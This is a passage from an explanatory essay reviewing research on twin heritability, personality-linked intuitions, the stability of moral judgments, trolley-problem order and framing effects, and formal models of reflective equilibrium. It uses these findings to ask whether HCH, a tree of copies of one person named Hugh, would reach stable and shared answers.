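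Identical twins share practically all their genes, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers can therefore estimate an attitude's heritability, the proportion of its variance that comes from genetic differences, by subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and doubling the result. If an attitude correlates at 0.6 between identical twins and at 0.4 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. A shared upbringing accounts for another 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 comes from each twin's own experiences and measurement error. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude.

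Twin researchers have generally found that identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do in their political attitudes, though identical twins still often disagree. Much less is known about philosophical views. Willoughby, Love and colleagues (2018), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Intuitive Judgments About the Heritability of Behavior*, treat the link between inherited personality and lasting philosophical disputes as speculation. At the time, they were studying adopted siblings to learn how much genes and environment influence people's beliefs about free will. Adopted siblings help separate the two influences because they grow up together without sharing the genes that biological siblings share.

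Heredity can explain only a little of the disagreement about free will through extraversion alone. If genes account for half of the variance in extraversion, and extraversion accounts for 4% of the variance in judgments about free will, then genes account for about 2% of the variance in those judgments through extraversion. Genes could have more influence through other traits.

Heritability matters less for HCH than for the history of philosophy, where it helps to explain why each new generation might repeat an old dispute. Hugh's copies share his upbringing and memories as well as his genes, so HCH preserves a conviction he picked up at university as faithfully as one he was born inclined to hold. In the example above, the correlation of 0.6 between identical twins is therefore a minimum for how consistently one person would answer. Two copies of Hugh share everything he would share with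 a twin, and also the experiences that only he had. Only measurement error and passing influences, such as his mood at the time, would make his answers vary.

### From a small correlation to a different answer

In *The Philosophical Personality Argument*, Feltz and Cokely (2012) use these findings to challenge philosophical method. Philosophers treat intuitions as evidence for their claims, and some differences in those intuitions correlate with differences in personality. Feltz and Cokely argue that the claims a philosopher endorses therefore depend at least partly on personality.

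Personality explains 4% of the variance, which leaves 96% to explain. Feltz and Cokely respond in their 2024 book that they never claimed personality was the only cause of these differences, a view they call "very implausible". They need only show that it is one of the factors. This is a fair defence of the word "partly", but it also limits what their argument can tell us about HCH. A factor can influence what people believe without being strong enough to keep them disagreeing after much more reflection, so the prediction that people will never reach consensus needs further support.

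Critics can also object that a participant's rating of John is a first reaction, whereas HCH is supposed to deliver Hugh's considered judgment. Feltz and Cokely reply that careful thinkers still reason from their intuitions, so an extravert and an introvert might each build a technically correct argument on a different intuition and end up disagreeing more than they did at first. They also point out that intuitions linked to personality are stable. People who notice that their judgment of a case changes from day to day have a reason to distrust it, but an extravert who feels the same way about John every time doesn't have that reason, and neither would the extravert's copies.

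This reply shows how a difference in temperament could survive reflection, but not that it usually does. Feltz and Cokely acknowledge that people seeking reflective equilibrium sometimes discard an intuition that conflicts with their other beliefs. Hugh might know about the extraversion studies and decide to give his feelings about murderers less weight. Whether he would depends on his standards of argument, which are among his starting commitments.

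The correlations also don't establish that extraversion causes people to be compatibilists. Feltz and Cokely note that personality is heritable and fairly stable from early adulthood. People are therefore unlikely to become warm and sociable because they have adopted compatibilism. But something like a religious upbringing could affect both how sociable people are and what they think about responsibility, and experimenters can't rule this out by assigning people to be extraverts.

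Research on another kind of judgment suggests how extraversion might have its effect. Suppose a company's chairman pursues a profitable plan, knowing that it will harm the environment but not caring whether it does. Most people judge that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the plan would help the environment instead, most judge that he did not help it intentionally. *Individual Differences, Judgment Biases, and Theory-of-Mind* reports two experiments in which extraversion predicted these judgments, partly through differences in people's concepts of intentional action. Some people may count an effect as intentional if the chairman knew it would happen, while others may require that he was trying to bring it about. If extraverts and introverts mean different things by "intentional", their copies could give opposite answers forever without disagreeing about what the chairman did.

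A small effect on each judgment can also become a large effect on the final answer. Suppose HCH's answer to a large question depends on the average of 25 judgments by different copies, and extraversion correlates at 0.2 with each of them, always in the same direction. If everything else that affects the judgments varies independently from one to the next, averaging cancels most of it but leaves the effect of extraversion. Extraversion then accounts for about 51% of the variance in the average across base humans, or 81% with 100 judgments. If the other influences are instead lasting features of the person, they don't cancel out, but then the answer depends on the person anyway.

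This calculation assumes that HCH only averages first reactions, but a copy who finds a decisive argument can overrule any number of them. It also assumes that extraversion shifts judgments in the same direction throughout the tree, which the evidence doesn't support. Feltz and Cokely report that in three English-language experiments, extraversion did not reliably predict judgments about a man whose actions were inevitable because a special book had foretold them, though it did in a later experiment in Spanish. The effect of Hugh's temperament may depend on which question his copies consider, even when the questions are as closely related as fate and determinism.

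## How stable are one person's judgments when questions are repeated or reordered?

Traits such as extraversion explain so little of people's disagreement about philosophy that much of the rest could come from the path a person's reflection happens to take, rather than from who the person is. Asking the same people the same questions again is one way to test this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, did so with six dilemmas in which somebody can save five people by causing one person's death. Their 288 participants, nearly all British, rated each dilemma from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), then rated the same six again about a week later.

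Almost half of the ratings changed. In 14% of cases the participant switched sides, for instance from thinking the agent should make the sacrifice to thinking the agent should not, and these reversals averaged 3.6 points. The ratings from the two weeks correlated at 0.66. A correlation between repeated measurements estimates the share of the variance that comes from differences between people, so about two-thirds of it came from differences that lasted the week. The other third came from whatever differed between the two occasions, including slips such as a careless click.

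The reversals were spread across many participants. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed once and 21% reversed more than once. If everyone were equally likely to reverse, with a 14% chance on each dilemma, the figures would have been about 40%, 40% and 20%.

Changing one's mind for good reasons is not a problem for moral philosophy, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that their participants were doing this. Most of the participants returned for a third round, and the odds of reversing on a dilemma were almost five times higher for those who had already reversed on it, whereas people who have been persuaded should usually stay persuaded. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Perhaps most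 people were settled on some of the dilemmas and torn about one or two.

Much of this variation would disappear in HCH, where no copy of Hugh is more tired than another. But the copies rarely receive exactly the same question. When Hugh is torn, a trivial difference in wording might change a copy's answer, much as a bad night's sleep might change a participant's.

### Stable leanings

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, drew a more reassuring conclusion from similar data. They gave 122 adults five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart, and also found a correlation of 0.66. However, they correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so single answers in the 2017 study were probably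 less stable than its correlation suggests.

In two further studies, 130 and 327 people each made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to affect how willing people are to sacrifice one person for several. People kept their positions relative to one another across the contexts, and averages over many judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

A person can change their answer while keeping the same position relative to other people. Suppose Hugh rates the wrongness of a sacrifice at 3 and Harriet rates it at 5, and a new context adds two points to everybody's rating. Hugh is still more willing than Harriet to accept the sacrifice, but he now thinks it is wrong. That change would matter to someone who wants a yes-or-no answer from HCH, but a correlation between ratings in the two contexts would not show it.

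Averaging would help in HCH too. If passing influences are independent, averaging ten judgments of the same case would raise the between-person share from two-thirds to about 95%. But averaging would not remove an influence that affected all ten copies, such as the way Hugh worded the question.

An earlier study by Rehren, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were roughly as stable as answers to two questionnaires on general moral statements, even though such dilemmas set one moral concern against another, which could make judgments unusually unstable. Convictions about real issues may last longer. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) analysed five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral. According to *On The Stability of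 Moral Preferences*, researchers who collect people's moral preferences to guide AI systems almost always ask only once.

### Trolleys in a different order

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave each participant the dilemmas in the same order both times, so their results leave out the effect of order. The best-known evidence about order comes from two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path.

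People who see Push first tend to say that pushing the man is wrong, and then that flipping the switch is about as bad. People who see Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch, but they do not then conclude that pushing is acceptable too. The order therefore affects judgments about Switch more than judgments about Push.

Most experiments of this kind before the early 2010s used people without philosophical training (Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*), so defenders of philosophers' intuitions could reply that experts would do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this reply in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups.

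The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. After the philosophers had all read the same cases in different orders, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of producing it. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why Switch might be permissible and Push not. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck makes a person more blameworthy, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among people with philosophy doctorates who specialized or claimed competence in ethics,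 the figures were 62% and 29%.

The evidence that order affects which principles people endorse is weaker than the evidence that it affects their judgments about cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Order again changed judgments about the cases, but 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed double effect, compared with 62% of the others. This difference is in the opposite direction from the original result and could easily be due to chance. However, the new questionnaire contained different cases, and too few philosophers answered under conditions like the original ones for a proper comparison.

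### "Saved" or "will die"

The 2015 experiment also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. In the trolley cases, some participants read about dropping the victim through a trapdoor (Drop) instead of pushing him.

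| Judgment | One version | The other version | Minimum whose answer depends on the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally bad (everyone) | 24%, Switch first | 45%, Push first | 21% |
| Drop and Switch are equally bad (everyone) | 46%, Switch first | 70%, Drop first | 24% |
| The two trolley cases are equally bad (ethics specialists) | 26%, Switch first | 56%, Switch second | 30% |
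| The gamble is better (philosophers) | 32%, "saved" | 79%, "die" | 47% |
| The gamble is better (other academics) | 43%, "saved" | 83%, "die" | 40% |

Each person in these comparisons saw only one version, assigned at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. If 32% choose the gamble in one version and 79% in the other, then at least 47% of people would answer the two versions differently, allowing for sampling error. The figure could be as high as 89%, because some people might switch in the opposite direction.

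This also limits how much of the variance can come from the person. If a coin toss decided which wording each philosopher read, the path would account for at least 48% of the variance in their choices, leaving at most 52% for lasting differences between philosophers. In the week-long study, where wording and order stayed essentially the same, the corresponding share for lasting differences was about two-thirds.

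Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing different people doesn't show accurately how common framing effects are, so they tested four types of framing on the same people. A bound like the one above still holds, but we can't use it to identify which people are affected.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the philosophers were consistently reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make it reasonable to prefer the certain programme only in the "saved" version. Each participant read that scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, in either order, with opposite wording. If people were reading the numbers this way, the second scenario should have produced the same gap between wordings as the first, but answers to it were closer to 50/50.

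Adding irrelevant options can also change people's judgments. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that people would be more willing to push the man in Push if the case included further options, even if those options had no bearing on whether pushing was right. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tests this on lay people and expert moral philosophers, and reports that the extra options increased the ratings for pushing overall.

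### Order in a tree of copies

HCH can separate cases more thoroughly than a questionnaire can. Hugh can send Switch to one copy and Push to another, so that each copy sees its case first. In the 2015 experiment, which used a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), participants who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, and those who saw Push first rated Push 5.5. If Hugh is typical, he will receive two quite different ratings. If he instead describes both cases to a single copy, starting with Push, that copy may well rate them the same.

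The difference could then grow. If Hugh receives two different ratings, he might adopt double effect to explain why they differ, but he would have no need to if he heard that the cases are equally bad. If he passes the principle on to copies working on war or medicine, their answers will depend on how he happened to divide a question about trolleys. The 2012 results suggest that this could happen, and the 2015 results make it less likely that it would happen often.

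Hugh could guard against order effects by having copies answer the questions in both orders. If one copy judges Switch acceptable and another judges it wrong, he learns that his judgment about Switch is unstable, but he still has to decide which copy to believe, if either. It is also unclear whether warning him about order effects would help. Schwitzgebel thought that a warning might weaken the effect, but that it might also strengthen it by making people more eager to be consistent with their first answer. Even if a warning made the copies' answers stable, those answers might be wrong.

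Choosing a base human with settled views might not avoid the problem. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect were no less affected by order than the rest. Philosophers who claimed expertise were also no less affected. These subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest advantage, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that they still wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers helped make the trolley problem famous, to change her verdict with the order of the cases.

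The order in which people first encountered cases in the past may also affect their judgments. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's report, the philosopher Michael Otsuka discussed cases in which the side-track loops back towards the five, so that diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one. Many moral philosophers think that diverting it is permissible, and Otsuka suggested that this might be because Thomson introduced the looping case alongside the ordinary one. When he instead showed students a looping case after a version of Push, most of those who gave an opinion thought that killing the one was wrong in both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and seen no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the papers' conclusions.

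If Otsuka is right, the order in which Hugh encountered these cases as a student shaped his starting commitments. That order could make his answers differ from Harriet's, but it could not make his copies' answers differ from one another.

### Does stopping to think change the answer?

The people in these experiments answered quickly, and philosophers often object that only careful judgments should count. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested this objection in *On Second Thought*, which reports five experiments with more than 1,800 people. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, while lay people are divided.

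Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of making people reflect. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering. Others expected double pay for the right answer, knew that they would have to explain their reasoning, or solved a mathematical puzzle first. Their answers hardly differed from those of a control group. In 18 comparisons, Kneer and colleagues count two signs of influence, only one of which was statistically significant by itself. People who expected double pay were more likely to say that Wanda knew the time, though in the previous experiment the same offer had seemed to have the opposite effect. People who answered slowly, or who said that they enjoyed analytic thinking, answered much like everyone else.

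Kneer and colleagues suggest that reflection typically leads people to find reasons for the judgment they already made. If reflection works this way in HCH, Hugh's copies would use their unlimited time to build an ever stronger case for his first reactions, and Harriet's copies would do the same for hers. Both would reach stable answers, but those answers would differ wherever their first reactions did.

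But these experiments compare group totals, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The experiments could also have missed small effects.

In other studies, reflection did change moral judgments. In a 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants were less likely to rate the two trolley cases as equally bad (39% versus 54% of the others), but the order of the cases affected them just as much. PsyPost reports three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which people who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. Whether they were also more sensitive to consequences varied across the experiments.

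HCH would involve more than a pause. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen thinks that finding out someone's considered judgment requires a dialogue in which a questioner varies the examples and draws out implications. Hugh can do this with his copies. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't address this kind of reflection, but they doubt that philosophers usually do it when they judge a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which people sometimes changed their moral beliefs after hearing a strong counterargument, or after realizing that a judgment conflicted with a principle they accepted. A copy of Hugh could present such a counterargument or point out such a conflict, as long as Hugh is capable of thinking of it.

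Some odd judgments may not be mistakes, so reflection may not correct them. For example, people are more willing to say a film executive knew a policy would make films worse than to say he knew it would make them better, even when the two stories are otherwise alike. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side-effect effect?* (2026) challenges the view that this asymmetry comes from errors. In three experiments, participants saw both versions together, took a test of reflective thinking, or received an explanation of the effect. If the asymmetry is part of Hugh's concept of knowledge, his copies could examine it indefinitely and still have no reason to give it up.

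All these studies cover periods from minutes to months, and none required more than a few minutes' reflection on each case. Philosophers' answers to the PhilPapers surveys span eleven years, but the published swings compare group totals, so they don't show how many individuals changed their answers. This evidence doesn't show whether much longer reflection would weaken or strengthen an early order effect. Participants in an experiment see the cases in only one order, whereas Hugh's copies could consider ten cases in all 3,628,800 possible orders. If the verdicts conflicted, Hugh would have to decide how to weigh them, using the standards of argument he started with.

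## Does reflection come to rest at one point, and is it the same point for everyone?

Christiano's definition of considered judgment uses the term "reflective equilibrium", which comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, adjusting judgments and principles until they fit each other is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Hugh and Harriet would probably use something like it in HCH, so it matters whether the method can lead one person to several equilibria, and whether it leads different people to the same one.

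### Harriet looks for a principle

Suppose Harriet starts with three judgments: hurting a stray cat for fun is wrong, breaking a promise to a friend who will be upset is wrong, and breaking a secret promise to a dead friend is not wrong. To explain all three, she tries the principle that an act is wrong if and only if it makes some creature's experience worse.

The principle fits Harriet's judgments, but it also applies to cases she hasn't considered. It implies, for instance, that a man who deceives his wife all her life does nothing wrong if neither she nor anyone else ever feels the effects. If Harriet can accept this, her principle and her judgments agree, and she is in equilibrium. If she can't, she has to abandon the principle, qualify it, or overrule her feeling that the man does wrong. Any of these changes may conflict with another of her judgments, so she may have to go back and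 forth many times.

If Harriet only tidies up the judgments she started with, she reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. To reach the wide equilibrium he recommended, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about related matters such as psychology. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could. With unlimited copies of Harriet, HCH could get much closer to this ideal than one philosopher can.

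Philosophers disagree about how much a person's starting judgments should count during reflection. Catherine Elgin thinks a person should not give them up without a reason. Michael DePaul gives them no special standing, so someone might abandon most of them after converting to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche. The more the starting judgments count, the more we should expect the end point to depend on who is reflecting.

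### Would everyone reach the same equilibrium?

Rawls raised the question of whether different people would reach the same reflective equilibrium, but declined to speculate about the answer. He acknowledged that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, because the principles they settle on may depend on their starting judgments or on "the course of reflection itself". In his later work he hoped for a more limited agreement, in which utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers accept the same political principles for different reasons. Agreeing on the answer but not the reasons could be enough for someone who wants HCH to answer one particular question. For example, Hugh and Harriet both think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend who will be upset, even if they never agree about why.

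The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that convergence within each person is necessary but not sufficient for convergence between people. If Hugh's reflection could end at either of two answers, nothing guarantees that he and Harriet will end at the same one. Even if each of them could end at only one answer, Hugh's might differ from Harriet's.

Kelly and McGrath thought that people might end at different equilibria because they start from different judgments. In an extreme case, someone might start out firmly convinced that killing at random is morally required, and build coherent principles around that conviction. Kelly and McGrath therefore proposed that reflection should start only from judgments the person is justified in holding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most defenders of the method reject such a filter, because they expect reflection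 itself to settle which judgments are justified. In HCH, a filter would also give a good deal of influence to whoever decided which of Hugh's convictions to remove.

### Turning the method into a calculation

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium are usually too vague to show where anybody would end up. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, therefore built a model of narrow equilibrium that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of n sentences on some topic, and a fixed set of arguments that determine which sentences imply which. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences they accept or reject, and they may have no view on the rest. Their theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. A score between 0 and 1 measures how good the combination is, given the commitments C₀ with which the person started:

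Z(C, T) = α_A · Account(C, T) + α_S · Systematicity(T) + α_F · Faithfulness(C, C₀)

The three weights, α_A, α_S and α_F, add up to 1. Each of the three measures equals 1 − x², with a different x:

- For account, which is how well the theory fits the commitments, x is a total penalty divided by n. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person isn't committed to.
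- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that the theory implies (including the principles themselves). A theory with a single principle therefore gets full marks.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divided by n. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

In the model, the person begins by choosing the theory that scores highest with their starting commitments. They then choose the commitments that score highest with that theory, and keep alternating between the two steps. If several options tie for the highest score and the current one isn't among them, they pick one of the tied options at random. The process stops at a fixed point, where neither step changes anything.

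### Hugh and Harriet in seven sentences

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences whose content they leave unspecified. The first sentence implies the third, fourth and fifth and rules out the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and rules out the fourth. The sentences could stand for the following claims about right and wrong. Harriet starts from three of them and Hugh from another three.

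| Sentence | Harriet, start | Harriet, end | Hugh, start | Hugh, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An act is wrong if and only if it makes some creature's experience worse | – | Yes | – | No |
| 2. Betraying someone's trust is always wrong, even if nobody feels the effects | – | No | – | Yes |
| 3. Hurting a stray cat for fun is wrong | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| 4. Breaking a secret promise to a dead friend is not wrong | Yes | Yes | – | No |
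| 5. Breaking a promise to a friend who will be upset is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Deceiving a wife who never finds out is wrong | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Passing on a patient's secrets is wrong | – | – | Yes | Yes |

With the weights Beisbart and colleagues use in this example (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness), Harriet's best theory is the principle about experience. It implies all three of her judgments and three things she isn't yet committed to: the principle itself, the rejection of the principle about trust, and the claim that the deceived wife's husband does nothing wrong. The penalty for these extra implications is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so account is 1 − (0.9/7)² ≈ 0.983 and the score is about 0.994. The principle about trust would score only 0.927. Harriet then accepts those three things as well, which raises her score to 1, and stops there.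 Hugh goes through the same steps with the principle about trust and also ends with a score of 1.

At the start, one person could consistently hold all five of Hugh and Harriet's judgments. By the end, they contradicted each other on four of the seven sentences, because each had adopted a principle that went beyond the judgments it was meant to explain. Hugh, for example, had no opinion about the dead friend until he adopted a principle that implied one.

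Suppose Hugh starts with all five judgments, from the third sentence to the seventh. No single principle covers them, and two theories tie for the best score. One combines the principle about trust with the judgment about the cat as a second principle, and the other combines the principle about experience with the judgment about patients' secrets as a second principle. If Hugh picks the trust theory at random, he first reverses his judgment about the dead friend. He then stops treating the judgment about the cat as a principle, because one principle is simpler than two, and finally gives up that judgment because nothing in his theory supports it. His score rises from 0.970 to 0.987, then 0.991, then 0.992. If he had picked the experience theory, he would have ended where Harriet did, also with a score of 0.992.

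A real person would be unlikely to lose the conviction that it is wrong to hurt cats because a theory about trust doesn't cover them. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every commitment as equally firm, though real people hold some convictions much more firmly than others. Small changes to the weights can also change the result. If 0.1 of the weight moved from systematicity to faithfulness, Hugh would keep his judgment about the cat even though his principle doesn't explain it. This one small example shows how ties and divergence can arise, but not how common they are.

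### Thousands of random starting points

Simulations with this model have since measured how often different agents end up at the same point. They used 13,000 randomly generated structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. In each structure, two agents started from different random sets of commitments, making 26,000 starting sets in all. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. The agents did not communicate, and the computer followed every branch when there was a tie.

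The analysis counted only end points that met two conditions, which together we can call full equilibrium. The score must be the highest that any combination of commitments and theory could achieve from that starting set, and the theory must imply all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. An agent who stops short of this can still improve their position, so critics could not fairly blame the method for disagreements among such agents.

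Of the 26,000 starting sets, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to exactly one. In 2,444 structures, both agents had exactly one, and it was the same one in 648 (27%). Most agents who reached a full equilibrium could therefore reach only one, but two such agents usually reached different ones.

The 77% figure probably overstates how stable an agent's reflection was. The calculation leaves out the nearly half of starting sets that never led to a full equilibrium, as well as any branch that ended at a less than optimal point. The 27% figure depends on how the pairs were chosen, because the starting sets in a pair ranged from nearly identical to very different.

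Two agents can agree about a lot without agreeing about everything, so the simulations also included two more lenient measures. Two sets of commitments are compatible if one person could consistently accept both. Among pairs in which both agents reached a full equilibrium, only 7% were compatible at the start, but 31% were compatible at the end. (An agent with several full equilibria contributed several pairs.) Of the pairs that began compatible, 17% ended incompatible, as Hugh and Harriet did, while 27% of those that began incompatible ended compatible.

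Part of this improvement comes from agents removing their own contradictions rather than moving closer to each other's views. A pair counts as incompatible whenever either agent's commitments are inconsistent, as the random starting sets often were. If Harriet begins with a contradiction and removes it, she may become compatible with Hugh without moving closer to his views.

The other measure, similarity, is less vulnerable to this problem. It adds 2 for each sentence on which the agents contradict each other and 1 for each on which only one of them has a view, divides the total by twice the number of sentences, and subtracts the result from 1. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, though for Hugh and Harriet, who start with three judgments each, it falls from 0.71 to 0.29. Agents who started out more similar tended to end up more similar.

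How much agreement increased depended on the weights, and particularly on systematicity:

| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | Agents with only one full equilibrium | Two agents reach the same one | Compatible, start to end | Similarity, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% to 57% | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% to 31% | 0.46 to 0.57 |
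| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% to 31% | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% to 30% | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% to 23% | 0.54 to 0.55 |

The starting figures vary because different pairs reach full equilibrium under different weights. Systematicity probably helps because few theories have a small set of principles that implies a lot, so agents who value simplicity have fewer theories to choose from. When systematicity had a weight of only 0.1, reflection hardly made agents more similar.

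Critics sometimes complain that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. A further set of simulations tested this by trying every possible starting set in 30 structures, 2,186 per structure. In a typical structure, about 870 starting sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different end points. This fits DePaul's expectation that wide reflective equilibrium will leave a small number of rival moral views. But in all 30 structures, every sentence was accepted at some end point and rejected at another, so somebody free to choose any starting set could get either answer to any question. Real people do not start from random commitments, and hardly anyone starts by thinking that it is fine to hurt cats, so the range of answers they could reach is probably narrower.

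### Ten agents who all start alike

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. Their agents consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new counterexample. Each case is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions. For promises, the questions might include whether the friend is alive and whether anyone will find out. A rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases can differ from it. For example, a rule might say that breaking this promise is wrong, and so is breaking any promise that differs from it in at most one respect. With five questions there are 32 cases and 128 possible rules, excluding rules that accept every case or none. If all the rules were equally likely, two agents would end with the same rule less than 1% of the time.

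An agent who has no intuition about a case, or whose intuition agrees with the rule, classifies the case as the rule requires. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the decision. Agents differ in how often they choose each response. One type might change the central case 94% of the time and use each of the other three responses 2% of the time, while another type picks a response at random.

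Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made equilibrium easy to reach in their model. An agent never reconsiders a case it has classified, and if it postpones a case, it no longer has an intuition about that case when it returns to it. Every agent therefore ends with a rule that fits all its classifications. Baumgaertner and Lassiter then ran ten agents at a time, without letting them communicate, and counted how many different equilibria the group reached.

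When the agents started with different rules, the number was close to ten on average. Agents that started with the same rule separated less, but they still tended to separate, especially when they had more intuitions, because each intuition can conflict with the rule and two agents can respond to that conflict differently. Agents who usually changed their tolerance ended closer together than those who usually changed the central case, because there are fewer tolerances to choose from. Giving the intuitions a common pattern, so that agents could find a case intuitively acceptable only if it had a particular feature, reduced the separation only when intuitions were rare.

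The agents did well when they shared nearly everything: the starting rule, the way they responded to conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share all this. They agree with Kelly and McGrath that within-person convergence is not sufficient, but conclude that different starting points are not the only reason. Even agents who start with the same rule and intuitions, and consider the cases in the same order, can reach different equilibria because they make different choices along the way.

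Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model may exaggerate divergence. Its agents can never reconsider a case, so an early difference between two of them can't be undone later. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue instead that real people will find convergence harder than the idealized agents do, because they chose simplifications that favour equilibrium. But a simplification that helps each agent reach an equilibrium may make it harder for different agents to reach the same one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognize something like this trade-off, noting that agents without such restrictions might never reach an equilibrium at all.

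Counting different equilibria also hides partial agreement. With five questions and the highest tolerance, a rule accepts every case except the one that differs from its central case in all five respects. Two agents with that tolerance but different central cases therefore disagree about only two of the 32 cases. They still count as having reached different equilibria, just as two agents who disagree about most cases do.

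### Ten people, or one person ten times?

The claim about identical starting points is in effect a claim about one person, because ten agents with the same rule, intuitions and dispositions are much like one person who reflects ten times. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say an agent has converged if it reaches any equilibrium, but Kelly and McGrath's argument requires all of one person's runs to end at the same equilibrium. If the ten agents end at different equilibria, the one person they stand for lacks within-person convergence, even though every run comes to rest.

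In the model, agents choose differently partly by chance, since an agent who changes the central case 94% of the time will occasionally do something else. Small differences in wording could have the same effect on copies of Hugh. One copy might revise the rule in response to a counterexample about a dying friend, while another, given a drier version of the same counterexample, might ignore the intuition.

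The order of the cases is easier to control. In the model, agents who considered the cases in different orders diverged more, so Hugh could have all his copies use the same order. He could also write a policy for handling conflicts, such as "revise the rule before you overrule an intuition", and attach it to every question. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that courts do something similar when they require judges to follow precedent. Both steps would make Hugh's copies more consistent, but if a slightly different opening question had led him to write the opposite policy, they might all have agreed on a different answer.

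### How far the results depend on the settings

The weights in Beisbart and colleagues' model are a choice, so we should ask how much the results depend on them. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran the original model and three variants with 36 combinations of weights. They used 200 random structures of six to nine sentences and 20 starting sets for each size, for a total of 576,000 set-ups.

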